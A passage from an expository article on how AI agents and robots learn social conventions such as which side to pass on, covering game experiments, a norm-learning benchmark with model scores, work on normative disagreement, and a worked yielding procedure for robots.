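The researchers wrote these principles into instructions for a language model, then trained a small, fast network to copy the model's decisions so that it could play against people in real time. Together, a person and the program scored 43% above the average for two people, and nearly four times as much as when the instructions only described the task.

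Part of that gain comes from caution. The norm-based program's total was only 12% higher than that of a program instructed simply to put avoiding collisions first. By these figures, the cautious program also scored about 28% above the human reference. The scoring favours caution because a collision lowers the score far more than losing the race does. The human reference also came from the original games between people, so the two sets of games may have differed in more than the partner.

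In the study's reinforcement-learning test, the norm learner received extra reward for the two players' joint prospects, and penalties for unpredictability and for angles that did not add up to 90°. Its estimated collision probability settled at about 0.05 during training, compared with 0.15 for the learner with only the task reward. In a tournament of ten programs, the norm learner had the highest combined score, while the task-only learner scored well mostly at its opponents' expense.

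This supports adding norm rewards, with two reservations. The norm learner's weight on collision risk was also twice the other learner's (0.030 against 0.015), so the three principles may not account for the whole difference. Both learners played only against other programs, so the 43% does not apply to them.

Two results from games also matter for robots in corridors. A program playing against an identical copy scored poorly unless its instructions included advantage awareness, because two copies with the same attitude both push ahead or both hold back. A network trained only on the best human games did worse than networks also trained on mediocre ones, apparently because its examples included no recoveries from a bad start. A designer who collects examples of people passing should therefore keep those in which they first shuffle from side to side.

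### Newcomers who must discover the norm

*NormGym* tests whether an agent can learn a norm without being told it. A newcomer with its own errands enters a simulated café, shop or post office, where there are 6 to 10 agents in total. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as walking round the room in a particular direction, avoiding a forbidden door or queuing in an odd shape. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then finish its errands in new situations without breaking it.

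| Newcomer | Finished all errands without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| People (best performance for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% |

The errands were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol could mostly follow a norm once it was given one, but the models had trouble discovering the norm. Their stated beliefs improved over about the first 50 steps and then stayed much the same, although they kept breaking the norm and seeing the crosses. The human figure is generous because it uses the best performance for each norm, and it mainly shows that the task is possible.

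The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a cross, and gave up the belief only after it unexpectedly received a cross for something else. Most people said they relied on what they had watched, or equally on that and their own mistakes. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7%, but did not make it better at learning from others.

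A robot learning to pass people should rely more on watching uneventful passes than on its own violations, because uneventful passes are common and easy to observe, while its violations are collisions and near misses. NormGym is harder than a corridor because its norms are deliberately odd, whereas passing has only two likely conventions. It is also easier, because it marks violations with a red cross and people in a corridor give no such signal. Until language models get better at learning from behaviour in which nothing goes wrong, it would be better for a designer to count passes with an ordinary program and give the result to the model or the planner.

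### The cost of being flexible

An agent that can follow either convention can cooperate with more partners, but a partner that refuses to switch can exploit it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off in bargaining problems, where several outcomes are good for both agents but each prefers a different one. Agents trained by different developers to different standards of fairness often failed to cooperate, although each did well with agents trained to its own standard.

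Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. When an agent noticed that its partner was following another standard, it picked again at random from its own set instead of treating the partner as a cheat. Cooperation then broke down only between agents whose sets did not overlap. The drawback is that an agent that accepts two standards always ends up with the one its partner insists on.

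This conflict doesn't arise when agents pass on an open floor, because neither side is worth more. A robot that accepts both sides loses nothing by letting the other agent decide. The conflict returns when one side requires a detour. A flexible robot that keeps meeting a fleet that won't switch sides will make every detour itself, and its owner may reasonably object. For companies that share a building, agreeing on a rule is better than making their robots less flexible.

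### A procedure for meeting strangers

The following procedure combines these findings. Its numbers are illustrative. A pass is worth 1 and a block 0, as before.

1. **Observe.** Before the robot joins the traffic, record which side people take when they pass each other. Include people walking in both directions, and note where obstacles or doors made one side more convenient.
2. **Infer.** Compare three explanations: the building keeps right, it keeps left, or it has no convention. Suppose people take the right in 90% of passes under the first, 10% under the second and 50% under the third. In a country where most people keep right, the starting probabilities might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.
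3. **Adapt.** If one side is clearly in use, plan with a bonus for that side, even if the robot trained with a bonus for the other.
4. **Fall back to yielding.** If the evidence is mixed, stop early, leave room and let the other agent choose. Suppose the delay costs 0.2, so that yielding is worth 0.8. It is then the best choice unless the robot is at least 80% confident of the other agent's side.

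The table applies steps 2 to 4 to several sets of observations. As before, *p* is the probability that the next person keeps right.

| Passes seen | Building keeps right | Building keeps left | No convention | *p* | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.74 | yield |
| 1 right | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.84 | keep right |
| 1 left | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.47 | yield |
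| 4 left | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 | keep left |
| 3 right, 3 left | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.55 | yield |

The robot should ignore the passing bonus when deciding whether to yield. With an unconditional bonus of 0.25, it would value keeping right at *p* + 0.25 and stop yielding once *p* rose above 0.55, even though nearly half of its encounters would still end in a block. It should compare the chances of getting past without the bonus, and use the bonus only to choose between sides where those chances are about equal.

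How people pass each other is also only a first guess at how they pass a robot. Once the robot has encounters of its own, it should count them separately and give them more weight. It should also distinguish between the building's convention and what the person in front of it is doing. Someone who has already begun to drift left is going left, whatever everyone else in the building does. The robot should respond to that movement without changing its estimate for the next person very much.

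If both agents adapt, they can keep switching sides at the same time, as the simplest best responders do. They avoid this if each switches with probability ½ after a failure. The chance that exactly one of them switches is then ½, so they need two further encounters on average to find a match.

Yielding fails when two robots both do it, because they stop and stand facing each other. If they can exchange serial numbers, the one with the lower number can go first. If they can't, each can decide at random every second whether to move or wait, and it will take two seconds on average until exactly one of them moves. With a person, the robot should keep waiting off to one side, because people rarely need long to walk round a stationary object.
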